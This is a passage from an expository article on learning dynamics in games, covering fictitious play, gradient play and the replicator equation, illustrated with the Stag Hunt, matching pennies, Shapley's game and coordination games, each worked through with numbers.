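# Natural learning dynamics in games: simplicity, adaptivity and payoff monotonicity

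## Games, equilibrium and rules for changing strategy

In game theory, a learning dynamic is a rule by which the players of a repeated game, or the members of a large population, change their strategies over time in response to play or payoffs. Theorists have proposed dozens of these rules since about 1950, and they describe some as "natural" and others as contrived. Economists commonly predict that people will play a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. A common defence of that prediction is that ordinary players will reach an equilibrium if they keep playing. Whether they will depends on how they adjust their strategies, so assessing this defence requires knowing what makes a rule natural and where natural rules lead.

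### A game with numbers

A finite game has a finite set of players. Each player has a finite set of options, called pure strategies, and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' choices. A standard example is the Stag Hunt, given here with numbers in place of the letters used for payoffs in Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007). Two hunters choose separately between hare and stag. A hunter who chooses hare always catches one, worth 2. If both choose stag, they catch one and each gets 3, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing.

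| | The other hunts hare | The other hunts stag |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt hare** | 2 | 2 |
| **Hunt stag** | 0 | 3 |

The entries are the payoffs of the hunter choosing the row. The other hunter faces the same table.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each pure strategy, that add up to one, such as 0.2 for hare and 0.8 for stag. Payoffs then become expected payoffs. If the other hunter goes for stag with probability *y*, hunting hare still earns 2, while hunting stag earns 3*y*. The pair (2, 3*y*) is the payoff vector, which lists what each pure strategy earns against what the others are currently doing and so doesn't depend on the player's own mixture. At *y* = 0.8 the vector is (2, 2.4), and a hunter who plays hare with probability 0.2 and stag with probability 0.8 earns the weighted average, 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 2.32.

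A best reply is a strategy that earns the most against what the others are doing. Stag is the best reply to *y* = 0.8, and hare is the best reply to *y* = 0.5, where stag earns only 1.5. At *y* = 2/3 both options earn 2, so every mixture is a best reply. In general, a mixed strategy is a best reply when every pure strategy it uses has the highest entry in the payoff vector.

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1951) built his equilibrium from this idea. At an equilibrium point, "each player's strategy is optimal against those of the others". The Stag Hunt has three equilibria: both hunters go for hare, both go for stag, or both mix, choosing hare with probability 1/3 and stag with probability 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each hunter is indifferent between the two options, so a hunter's own payoffs give no reason to choose these probabilities over any others. They are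 right only because they keep the other hunter indifferent. Mixed equilibria are the hard case for any theory of learning because, as Toonsi and Shamma (2025) ask in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, it is unclear what would lead a player to that exact mixture without knowing the opponents' payoffs.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the other players do. Suppose that a hunter's half of the stag is worth 1 instead of 3. Hare earns 2 whatever the other hunter does, and stag never earns more than 1, so hare strictly dominates stag. The dominating strategy may also be a mixture. Suppose that one option always earns 1, a second earns 3 when the opponent goes left and 0 when the opponent goes right, and a third earns the reverse. Neither the second nor the third beats the first in both cases, but tossing a fair coin to choose between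 them earns 1.5 on average either way, so the coin toss strictly dominates the first option. No Nash equilibrium can involve a strictly dominated strategy, as Nash observed, because a player using one could always do better.

### Adding time

Nash also proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. His 1951 proof contains a formula that looks very much like a rule for changing strategy. The formula increases the probability of each pure strategy by the amount it would earn above the player's current payoff, or by zero if it would earn less, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

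If both hunters start with probability 0.8 on stag, each earns 2.32 on average. Stag earns 2.4, an excess of 0.08, and hare has no excess, so the new probability of stag is 0.88 / 1.08, or about 0.815. If they start at 0.5 instead, the average is 1.75 and hare has an excess of 0.25, so the probability of stag drops to 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. Nash showed that this step leaves the players' strategies unchanged exactly when they are at an equilibrium. He then proved that an equilibrium exists by applying Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from such a space of strategies to itself leaves some point unchanged.

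The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that players who repeat the step will reach it. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) trace a well-known learning rule, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, to Nash's existence proof, and note that this dynamic can cycle.

In general, a rule takes the present state and the present payoffs and returns a direction of change. In discrete time it gives the next state, and the players apply it again and again, as with the hunters above. In continuous time it gives a velocity, which one writes as

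ẋ = f(x, p),

where x is the player's mixed strategy, p is the payoff vector and the dot stands for the rate of change. More elaborate rules also keep an internal record, such as a running average or a forecast.

Toonsi and Shamma treat p as an external input. The function f stays the same from game to game, and the game only determines how the other players' strategies translate into payoffs. Once everyone follows some rule, strategies determine payoffs and payoffs change strategies. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, take this feedback loop to be the subject of evolutionary game theory. Keeping the rule separate from the game is useful in practice because a rule has to work in games its designer never looked at, which is harder than designing a procedure for the Stag Hunt from its payoff table.

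### One player or a whole population

So far x has stood for one player's probabilities, but it can also stand for shares of a population. Suppose many hunters are paired at random each day, and each always hunts hare or always hunts stag. If a share *y* of them hunts stag, a stag hunter meets another with probability *y* and earns 3*y* on average, while a hare hunter earns 2, the same payoffs as before. A population state, the list of shares, is mathematically the same as a mixed strategy, but nobody in the population needs to randomise. At the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of the hunters always hunt stag and one third always hunt hare.

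Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis gave two interpretations of equilibrium. Neither appears in his other publications, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar on his work. In one interpretation, rational players who know the whole game work out what to do in advance. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". The other, which he called "mass action", does not assume that participants know the structure of the game or have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes". They only gather evidence on how well their various pure strategies pay.

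In Nash's mass-action argument, there is one population for each position in the game, such as buyers and sellers, and one participant is drawn at random from each population every round. Nash supposes that every pure strategy has a stable average frequency in its population. Because participants in different positions do not collaborate, the chance of any combination of strategies is the product of their frequencies, just as if the players were mixing independently. Participants learn from experience what each pure strategy earns. They will then use only the best ones, and frequencies that are positive only on best strategies form an equilibrium.

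The weak point in Nash's argument is that he assumes, without showing, that the frequencies of strategies become stable. He concludes from this that they must be at an equilibrium. The economist Jörgen Weibull, speaking at the same seminar, took the thesis as an invitation to fill this gap by writing down how individuals revise their strategies and finding which states are at rest or stable. If each individual reconsiders at random moments and the population is very large, the randomness averages out and the shares of the population using each strategy follow a differential equation of the kind above.

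The mathematics is the same under both readings, but a rule that is plausible under one may be less plausible under the other. It is easy to imagine hunters in a crowd copying a more successful neighbour, but a lone player facing one opponent has nobody in the same position to copy and needs some other reason to change strategy in the same direction.

### Rest and stability

We assume only that whichever strategy currently earns more gains share from the other, as long as somebody is using it, and that shares don't change when the two earn the same. When less than 2/3 of the population hunts stag, hare earns more, so the share of stag hunters falls towards 0. When more than 2/3 hunts stag, stag earns more, and the share rises towards 1.

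A state is stationary if the rule prescribes no change there. This line has three stationary states, the two ends and the mark at 2/3, and they are the three equilibria of the Stag Hunt. If a few members of a population of hare hunters switch to stag, the population drifts back to hare, but a small disturbance to a population at 2/3 sends it all the way to one end or the other. So although the mixed state is a Nash equilibrium, no population following such a rule would stay near it for long.

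A stationary state is *Lyapunov stable* if, for any zone around it, however narrow, populations that start close enough to the state never leave that zone. It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, every population that starts close enough converges to it. Both ends of the line are asymptotically stable, and 2/3 is not even Lyapunov stable.

A state can have the weaker property, Lyapunov stability, without the stronger one. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in Rock-Paper-Scissors, when wins and losses are equal in size, a much-studied rule called the replicator equation moves the population in closed loops around the equal mixture, so a population that starts near the mixture stays near it but never reaches it. Convergence without Lyapunov stability is also possible, which is why the definition requires both. For example, on a one-way ring road with a single stopping place, a car that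 starts just past the stop returns to it only after driving the whole ring.

A stationary state need not be an equilibrium. In the version of the hunt where a share of the stag is worth 1, everyone would do better hunting hare. But if hunters change strategy only by copying one another, a population made up entirely of stag hunters never changes, because there is no hare hunter to copy. A single newcomer who hunts hare is enough to upset this state.

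Whether the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt is stable depends on the rule players use to change strategy as well as on the game itself, and some rules make it stable.

### Why convergence is not enough

In *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, Weibull (1998) imagines an economist showing a model to a non-economist friend. She asks why the people in the model can solve any mathematical problem and coordinate their expectations perfectly. The economist answers that real people, given time and familiarity, will behave *as if* they could. She then asks why the economist does not prove this.

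Her question has since become more pressing, because computer scientists have shown that finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in general, even with two players. According to Biggar and colleagues, economists commonly reply that the players "will eventually get there". That reply needs an account of how they get there. An equilibrium concept describes a situation that no player wants to leave, but it doesn't explain how players reach it. In *Simple Adaptive Strategies* (2012), Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, two economists whose work shaped much of the later debate, write that if an equilibrium concept is hard to reach dynamically, its justification "is shaky".

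Biggar and colleagues describe a rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game and from every starting point. It computes an equilibrium beforehand and moves every player straight towards it. They call this rule a toy, unappealing as a model of learning, because taking even one step is as hard as computing the equilibrium.

The Stag Hunt shows a more obvious defect. Suppose the chosen equilibrium is the mixed one and 90% of the population hunts stag. Stag then earns 2.7 and hare earns 2, yet the rule switches stag hunters to hare until the share hunting stag falls to 2/3, the equilibrium chosen in advance. The mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable under this rule, but that is no reason to expect hunters to play it, since no hunter who responds to payoffs would follow the rule.

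The dispute therefore depends on what "natural" means. In *Nash Equilibrium and Dynamics*, a talk for Nash's eightieth birthday, Hart (2008) said that "there are no general, natural dynamics leading to Nash equilibrium". By "general" Hart meant working in all games, and by "leading to" being at or near an equilibrium from some time on. The precomputed rule satisfies both conditions, so the statement can be true only if "natural" excludes that rule. It must also exclude others, such as trying every combination of strategies until one happens to be an equilibrium, which Hart explicitly ruled out.

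*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) relaxes the requirement of generality by covering typical games rather than all games. Simple adaptive rules lead to a pure-strategy equilibrium in all but a small fraction of the games that have one. This supports the prediction that players reach equilibrium in many games, but it does not cover games whose only equilibria are mixed, and it still requires some prior idea of which rules are worth considering.

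Theorists have not agreed on what makes a learning dynamic "natural". Toonsi and Shamma concede that the notion is "subject to interpretation", and they point to two families of tests in the literature. Hart and Mas-Colell ask whether a rule is simple and adaptive. Researchers in the evolutionary tradition, which Weibull drew together in a 1995 textbook, ask whether the strategies that earn more are the ones that spread. Most of the rules now being tested were proposed after the equilibrium they are meant to justify, but the oldest dates from about the time of Nash's thesis, and its inventor intended it for computing solutions to games.

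## Fictitious play and gradient play, 1949 to 1965

George Brown of the RAND Corporation invented fictitious play to solve large zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every such game has a value, the average payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can prevent the first from exceeding. Solving the game means finding this value and the mixed strategies that secure it. In *Notes on the Solution of Linear Systems Involving Inequalities*, Brown (1949) observed that the number of steps in existing iterative methods grew faster than the dimensions of the payoff table. He proposed a method in which the work at each step grows only in proportion to those dimensions.

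Brown explained his method by describing a statistician who has never heard of game theory and has to play the same game repeatedly. The statistician might reasonably choose, each time, the strategy that is "best against past history". This is a best reply to the mixed strategy whose probabilities are the observed frequencies of the opponent's past choices. The method simulates two such statisticians playing each other, on paper or in a machine, and takes the frequencies of their choices as an approximate solution. Brown called this fictitious play in the title of a 1951 paper.

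### Eight rounds of matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show heads with probability 1/2. Under fictitious play, the first player shows the side the second has shown more often, and the second shows the opposite of the side the first has shown more often. Suppose both begin with heads and a player who faces a tie repeats the previous choice.

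| Round | First player | Second player | First player's record (heads–tails) | Second player's record (heads–tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1–0 | 1–0 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 2–0 | 1–1 |
| 3 | heads | tails | 3–0 | 1–2 |
| 4 | tails | tails | 3–1 | 1–3 |
| 5 | tails | tails | 3–2 | 1–4 |
| 6 | tails | tails | 3–3 | 1–5 |
| 7 | tails | tails | 3–4 | 1–6 |
| 8 | tails | heads | 3–5 | 2–6 |

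In round 4 the first player switches to tails because the second has shown tails twice and heads once. The second player keeps playing tails until round 8, when the first player has shown more tails than heads.

Play comes in runs during which neither player changes action. If play continues past the end of the table, the runs last 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 rounds, and each later run is two rounds longer than the one before. The tenth run makes up about a fifth of all the rounds played by then, and the hundredth about a fiftieth. Each run therefore shifts the frequencies less than the last, and both players' shares of heads approach 1/2.

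A player needs rather little to follow this rule. They must know their own payoffs and see what the opponent does, but need not know the opponent's payoffs. However long the game has lasted, they only need to remember how many times the opponent has chosen each option. In each round they work out what each of their own options would earn on average against the frequencies of those choices and pick the best. The rule is also sensible against an opponent who uses a fixed mixed strategy, since the frequencies would settle on that strategy's probabilities. Economists later took up this reading, and Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) studied models in the spirit of fictitious play to explain how players might come to have correct beliefs about one another.

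When both players use fictitious play, each reacts to the other, so neither faces a fixed strategy. When Brown proposed the method, it was an open question whether the frequencies in their records would still converge.

### Robinson's theorem

Brown could show only that if the frequencies converge, they converge to a solution. He also had a worksheet, reprinted in the *Proceedings of a Second Symposium on Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery*, for a game with four rows and three columns. On each line, the payoff that the first player's mixture guarantees is a lower bound on the value of the game, and the most that the second player's mixture concedes is an upper bound. The bounds were 0 and 3.1 after one step and 1.40 and 1.47 after 25. Staff at Harvard thought their Mark III computer could carry out a thousand steps for a 40-by-40 game in under an hour.

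Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the two bounds converge to the value of every finite two-player zero-sum game from any starting point. The frequencies therefore approach the set of equilibria.

Her proof tracks the gap between the two bounds before division by the number of rounds, and splits the history into long blocks of equal length. If every option of both players is a best reply at some point during a block, no option's running total can be far from the others, and the gap at the end of the block is at most four times the largest payoff times the length of the block, whatever happened earlier. If some option is never a best reply during the block, the players behave as they would in a smaller game without that option, and the gap grows only slightly, provided the theorem already holds for smaller games. In both cases the gap grows more slowly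 than the number of rounds, so the gap per round goes to zero. The argument starts from games with a single option for each player, where the theorem is trivial, and extends to larger games by induction.

Robinson's theorem does not give a rate of convergence. Brown had conjectured that the gap per round shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. In matching pennies it shrinks more slowly, roughly like 2/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. After 43 rounds, for example, the first player's record is 21–22 and the second's is 15–28. A best reply to the second player's record would earn 13/43 per round, and a best reply to the first player's would earn 1/43, so the gap is 14/43, or about 0.33.

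Brown had based his conjecture partly on a related system of differential equations, and the continuous-time form of the rule suggests why. When a player's record already covers t rounds, one more round moves the frequencies a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the newest choice. The steps get smaller and smaller, but they become even if one measures time by the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the limit of small steps the rule becomes

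ẋ ∈ BR(y) − x,  ẏ ∈ BR(x) − y,

where x and y are the two players' frequencies and BR stands for the set of best replies. Each state moves straight towards a current best reply, and changes course when the best reply changes. The symbol ∈ replaces the equals sign because there may be several best replies at once.

Hofbauer and Sigmund give a short proof of convergence for this version, which Brown had sketched. Let V be the gap between the two bounds. In a zero-sum game, V is zero exactly at the equilibria, and its rate of change along every path is −V, so it decays exponentially. In matching pennies, V = |1 − 2x| + |1 − 2y|, where x and y are now the two players' shares of heads. If both shares are above 1/2, x moves towards 1 at speed 1 − x and y moves towards 0 at speed y, so V changes at the rate 2(1 − x) − 2y, which is −V. Exponential decay in logarithmic time corresponds to decay like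 1/n in the number of rounds n. The players in the table converge more slowly because each notices the other's changes a little late, and the delays add up.

The same equation also describes a population in which, at every moment, a small fraction of members reconsider and switch to a current best reply. Theorists call this the best-response dynamic. Here x describes what the population is doing now, whereas in fictitious play it records what a player has done.

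### What the players do while the frequencies settle

That difference matters for the defence of Nash equilibrium. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) distinguishes weak convergence, in which the frequencies approach an equilibrium, from strong convergence, in which the strategies that players use from round to round approach one. Robinson's theorem gives only weak convergence. The players in the table never randomise. They show the same side many times in a row, and an opponent who knew the rule could win every round. *Conditional Universal Consistency* points out that someone who can predict a player's next action can defeat any rule that never randomises. This weakness is one motive for the later smoothed variants of fictitious play.

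The gap between frequencies and play is even wider in a coordination game. Two people each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If the first starts with left and the second with right, each best-replies to the other's choice in round 2, so they swap sides and miss each other again. In round 3 both face a tie and repeat their last choices, in round 4 they swap back, and so on forever. In the long run each chooses left half the time, which is the mixed equilibrium of this game. The two players never earn anything, although they would each earn 1/2 per round on average if they mixed independently with the same frequencies.

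Brown's own version avoids this trap. To make calculation easier, he had the players move in turn. The second player sees the first choose left and replies with left, and their choices match from then on. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, found that almost all later authors had switched to simultaneous moves, which treat the players symmetrically, and had stopped mentioning the original. He proved that the alternating version always settles on a pure equilibrium in a large class of games. These games have no payoff ties, and a single function of the players' choices rises whenever one player makes a switch that raises their own payoff. With alternating moves, every change of play in such a game breaks down into individual improvements, each of which raises the function, so play cannot return to where it was. This argument fails when both players switch at once, because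 each improves only against what the other was doing before.

### Shapley's cycle

Robinson's theorem raised hopes that fictitious play would find equilibria outside zero-sum games too, and in 1961 Koichi Miyasawa proved that it does when two players have two options each. It can fail when they have three options each, as Shapley (1964) showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* with the following game, where each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

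| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's number. The column player wants to answer row 1 with column 3, row 3 with column 2 and row 2 with column 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option with probability 1/3.

Suppose both players start with option 1. The row player has no reason to switch, but the column player moves to column 3. Eventually the row player follows to row 3. The column player then moves to column 2, and the row player follows. Finally, the column player moves to column 1 and the row player follows, which returns them to their starting choices. Each cycle has six runs. With ties resolved as before, the first nine runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds.

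The eighth run shows why the runs grow so fast. The row player is choosing row 1, and the column player has just moved to column 3. The row player will not switch rows until column 3 overtakes column 1 in the record. Column 2 pulled 12 rounds ahead of column 3 during the fifth run, and column 1 had just drawn level with column 2 when the seventh run began. Column 1 then gained another 29 rounds on column 3 during the seventh run. The eighth run therefore has to last as long as the fifth and seventh combined, plus a few rounds for late switching.

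Every later run is likewise as long as the run before it plus the run three before it, apart from a small constant. The ratio of successive lengths therefore tends to the number θ that satisfies θ³ = θ² + 1, about 1.466, and the runs become almost ten times longer with each lap. The latest run here always makes up about a third of the history, which is enough to keep the frequencies moving, whereas in matching pennies its share became negligible. Shapley computed that the frequencies approach a closed hexagon around the equilibrium and never get close to the equilibrium itself.

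Shapley's proof covers every game in which the players rank the outcomes in a similar pattern, not just the game with payoffs of zero and one, and it also works for alternating moves and in continuous time. He thought that for fictitious play to fail, a game "must contain elements of both coordination and competition". In this game, the players compete over six of the cells and share an interest in avoiding the other three, which give both of them zero. The cycle does avoid those three cells. Each player's long-run average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, above the 1/3 that each would get at equilibrium.

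Such a cycle needs at least three options for each player, leaving aside games with payoff ties. Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, proved that continuous-time fictitious play approaches equilibrium in nearly all two-player games in which one player has only two options.

Shapley's game is stronger evidence against fictitious play as a description of behaviour than as a method of computation. During the eighth run, the row player chooses row 1 forty-four times in succession, sees column 3 every time and earns nothing. A real statistician would have noticed long before then that the opponent's recent choices were very different from the average of the whole record.

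### Gradient play

Gradient play, the other early rule, uses no record of past play that could become outdated. Each player shifts their own mixed strategy slightly in the direction that raises their payoff fastest, given the other players' current strategies.

Gradient play came from optimisation. In *Studies in Linear and Non-Linear Programming* (1958), Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa treated the problem of making the best use of scarce resources as a game between quantities and resource prices. The quantities move in the direction that increases an objective, while the prices move in the direction that decreases it, rising when a resource is over-used and falling when some is left over. J. B. Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) extended the method to any number of players, each adjusting their strategy within a permitted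 set in the direction that increases their own payoff. Rosen proved that the players converge to a unique equilibrium if their payoff functions satisfy a condition called diagonal strict concavity, which requires the functions to have enough curvature.

For a mixed strategy, the gradient is simply the payoff vector. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, derive the name of the rule from this fact: raising one probability slightly changes the expected payoff at a rate equal to the corresponding entry of p. A player cannot just add the payoff vector to the mixed strategy, though. Adding the payoff vector (2, 2.4) from the Stag Hunt, for instance, would increase the probabilities of both hare and stag. The changes have to sum to zero. The closest direction that meets this requirement, as Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic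 Evolutionary Dynamics*, shows, comes from subtracting the plain average of the entries from each of them. With n pure strategies, gradient play is therefore

ẋᵢ = pᵢ − (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n

as long as every probability is positive. In the Stag Hunt the plain average is 2.2, so the probability of stag rises at speed 0.2 and that of hare falls at the same speed.

The average in this formula gives every pure strategy equal weight, however seldom the player uses it. It generally differs from the player's expected payoff, which was 2.32 for the hunter with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Because of this difference, gradient play can fail some of Weibull's tests.

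The formula needs a correction at the edge of the set of mixed strategies, because a probability of zero cannot fall further. Suppose three strategies earn 4, 1 and 1. In the interior, their probabilities change at the rates 2, −1 and −1. If the third probability is zero, it stays at zero and the player averages over the other two only, which gives rates of 1.5 and −1.5. To handle both cases at once, Toonsi and Shamma add the payoff vector to the current strategy, find the valid mixed strategy nearest to the result, and move the player towards it.

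Matching pennies again shows what the rule does. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of heads. Heads earns the first player 2y − 1 and tails earns the negative of that, so the plain average is zero. The second player's payoffs are the reverse, with x in place of y. Gradient play gives

ẋ = 2y − 1,  ẏ = 1 − 2x.

If u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2, then u changes at the rate 2v and v at the rate −2u, and their effects on u² + v² cancel. The players' probabilities therefore circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, as long as the circle fits inside the square of possible probabilities. The first player raises the probability of heads while the second favours heads. The second responds by moving towards tails, and once the second favours tails, the first moves towards tails too.

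With discrete steps the players spiral away from the equilibrium, because a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. If they move by h times these rates, each step multiplies u² + v² by 1 + 4h². With h = 0.1, players who start at x = 0.6 and y = 0.5 move to 0.6 and 0.48, then to 0.596 and 0.46, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 2% a step. At the 86th step one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, and from then on the players go round near the edges of the square.

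Rosen's theorem does not apply here, because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities and so has no curvature. The same is true of mixed strategies in every finite game, and Toonsi and Shamma conclude from this that gradient play never makes an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every strategy asymptotically stable. Small deviations from such an equilibrium follow a linear system. A player's own deviation does not change their own payoff vector, so the diagonal blocks of the system's matrix are zero. The eigenvalues therefore add up to zero, so they cannot all have the negative real parts needed for deviations to die out. Gradient play can circle the equilibrium, as in matching pennies, or move away from it, as in the Stag Hunt, where the eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium are 1.5 and −1.5. Versions with additional memory can sometimes make such an equilibrium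 asymptotically stable.

Gradient play is attractive as a model of behaviour because it is gradual. A fictitious player switches entirely from one option to another as soon as the second becomes slightly better, whereas a gradient player shifts slowly when the difference is small and quickly when it is large. A gradient player needs to remember only their current mixed strategy, and the only arithmetic is an average and some subtractions. They don't need to know the payoff table if something else supplies the payoff vector.

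That vector is hard to obtain. It contains what every option would earn against the others' current probabilities, including options the player hardly ever uses, but in each round of play a player sees only one action by each opponent and one payoff. The rule also describes large populations poorly. If a thousand hunters all hunt hare when hunting stag would give a higher payoff, the formula implies that they start moving to stag at full speed immediately, though none of them has ever seen anyone bring home a stag.

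## Replicator dynamics and its behavioural derivations, 1978 to 1997

Under the replicator equation, a strategy spreads only through those who already use it. The equation began as a model of animals. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, started from the idea of evolutionary stability, which John Maynard Smith and George Price had introduced in 1973. A population's strategy is evolutionarily stable if it earns more than any other strategy introduced by a sufficiently small group of invaders. This definition describes when a population can resist invasion but not how its mix of strategies changes, and Taylor and Jonker wanted an equation for that change.

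Suppose that each animal keeps one strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring. Let nᵢ be the number of animals using strategy i, N the total number, and xᵢ = nᵢ/N the share. If the group using strategy i grows at the rate rᵢ, the whole population grows at the average of these rates, weighted by the shares. A ratio grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator, so the share xᵢ grows at the rate rᵢ minus the average. Taylor and Jonker let payoffs stand for reproductive success, so that rᵢ is the payoff pᵢ. This gives the replicator equation,

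ẋᵢ = xᵢ(pᵢ − p̄),

where p̄ = x₁p₁ + … + xₙpₙ is the average payoff in the population. Weibull's 1995 textbook adds births and deaths that have nothing to do with the game. They change every group's growth rate by the same amount and cancel out. A strategy can therefore gain users and still lose share, if the rest of the population multiplies faster.

The formula resembles that of gradient play, but the average weights each strategy's payoff by its share of the population, and the factor xᵢ makes the shares of rare strategies change more slowly. When 80% of hunters in the Stag Hunt hunt stag, stag earns 0.08 more than the average, so its share rises at a speed of 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, compared with 0.2 under gradient play. A share of zero stays at zero, and a positive share can approach zero but never reach it in finite time.

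For any two strategies in use, the ratio of their shares grows at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, whatever the rest of the population is doing. Adding a constant to all payoffs therefore does not affect the dynamics, and doubling them makes the population follow the same path twice as fast.

Strategies with higher payoffs gain on those with lower payoffs, but the population's average payoff may still fall. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If a share c of the population cooperates, cooperators average 2c and defectors 2c + 1. Defectors always do better, so c falls towards zero. The average payoff is 1 + c, so it falls from nearly 2 towards 1 if almost everyone cooperates at first. Switching to defection raises a player's own payoff but lowers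 the payoffs of the people they meet. In games where both players always receive the same payoff, the average rises along every path, though not necessarily to the highest possible level.

### A coordination game

Weibull illustrates the equation with a game in which two players want to choose the same option.

| | The other chooses A | The other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 4 | 0 |
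| **Choose B** | 2 | 3 |

Let x be the share of the population choosing A. Then A earns 4x and B earns 2x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − x. The two payoffs are equal at x = 0.6, the mixed equilibrium, where everyone earns 2.4.

At x = 0.7, A earns 2.8 and B earns 2.3, and the average is 0.7 × 2.8 + 0.3 × 2.3 = 2.65. The growth rate of A is 2.8 − 2.65 = 0.15, so its share rises at the speed 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. For a general x, the equation becomes

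ẋ = x(1 − x)(5x − 3).

The last factor is positive above 0.6 and negative below it, so the mixed equilibrium is unstable, like the one in the Stag Hunt. Close to 0.6, the speed is about 1.2 times the distance from it, so a small deviation doubles roughly every 0.6 units of time.

Theorists who reasoned about perfectly rational players had no such grounds for rejecting this equilibrium. They had proposed refinements, which are extra conditions meant to rule out implausible equilibria, but the mixed equilibrium satisfies them. For example, it survives if players occasionally make mistakes or if the payoffs change slightly.

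Other mixed equilibria are stable. Suppose two animals contest a resource worth 2, and each either displays or escalates. Two displayers get 1 each, an escalator takes the whole 2 from a displayer, and two escalators risk injury and average −1 each. If a share e of the population escalates, escalating earns 2 − 3e and displaying earns 1 − e. Escalating earns more than displaying when e is below 1/2 and less when e is above it, so the population converges to an even mix. This mix is evolutionarily stable. Taylor and Jonker proved that, except in degenerate cases, an evolutionarily stable state attracts every population that starts close enough to it.

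This stability depends on both animals coming from the same population. If residents and intruders form separate populations and slightly more than half of the residents escalate, intruders do better by displaying. As more intruders display, escalating becomes even better for the residents. The populations diverge until all the residents escalate and all the intruders display, or the reverse. According to Weibull's textbook, the only asymptotically stable equilibria of the standard replicator equation for several populations are those in which every player has a single best reply, which rules out all mixed equilibria.

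### Why economists took up the equation

In the foreword to that textbook, the game theorist Ken Binmore explains why economists needed a biological model. Many games have several equilibria, and theorists had tried to choose between them by strengthening the definition of rationality. By the late 1980s there were so many definitions that theorists could justify almost any equilibrium with one of them. Meanwhile, Maynard Smith was using game theory to predict the behaviour of insects, which hardly think, and laboratory experiments showed that people who reach an equilibrium usually do so by trial and error. It therefore seemed reasonable to predict which equilibrium would occur by studying the process of adjustment.

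The biological process may not be the right one for people, though, because a hunter who comes home with nothing does not usually die and leave his place to the child of a more successful hunter. Taylor and Jonker had remarked that individuals might also "switch to strategies that are doing well", but they derived their equation only for inheritance. People plausibly drift towards strategies that do well, but the replicator equation imposes the much stronger condition that a strategy's growth rate be exactly proportional to its payoff advantage over the average. During the 1990s, economists looked for individual behaviour that would produce this formula.

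### Copying the first person one meets

Jonas Björnerstedt and Weibull assumed that people reconsider their strategy at random moments, and do so more often when they are doing badly. Someone who reconsiders adopts the strategy of "the first man they meet in the street", in the words of the textbook, regardless of its payoff.

Let rᵢ be the rate at which users of strategy i reconsider. They leave strategy i at the total rate xᵢrᵢ, counting those who happen to copy another user of it. Across the whole population people reconsider at the average rate r̄, and a fraction xᵢ of them meet and copy a user of i. The difference between arrivals and departures is

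ẋᵢ = xᵢr̄ − xᵢrᵢ = xᵢ(r̄ − rᵢ).

If everyone reconsiders equally often, the strategy shares xᵢ stay constant. If the rate of reconsidering falls linearly with the payoff, so that rᵢ = a − bpᵢ, the constant a cancels and xᵢ changes at rate bxᵢ(pᵢ − p̄), which is the replicator equation at b times its usual speed.

With a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the coordination game, and 700 people at A and 300 at B, users of A reconsider at the rate 0.44 and users of B at 0.54. At these rates, 308 people at A and 162 at B reconsider in one unit of time, 470 in all. Since 70% of the people they meet use A, 329 of them end up at A. A therefore gains 21 users, or 0.021 of the population, which is 0.2 times the speed of 0.105 computed above. A grows because its users reconsider less often, even though nobody compares the two strategies.

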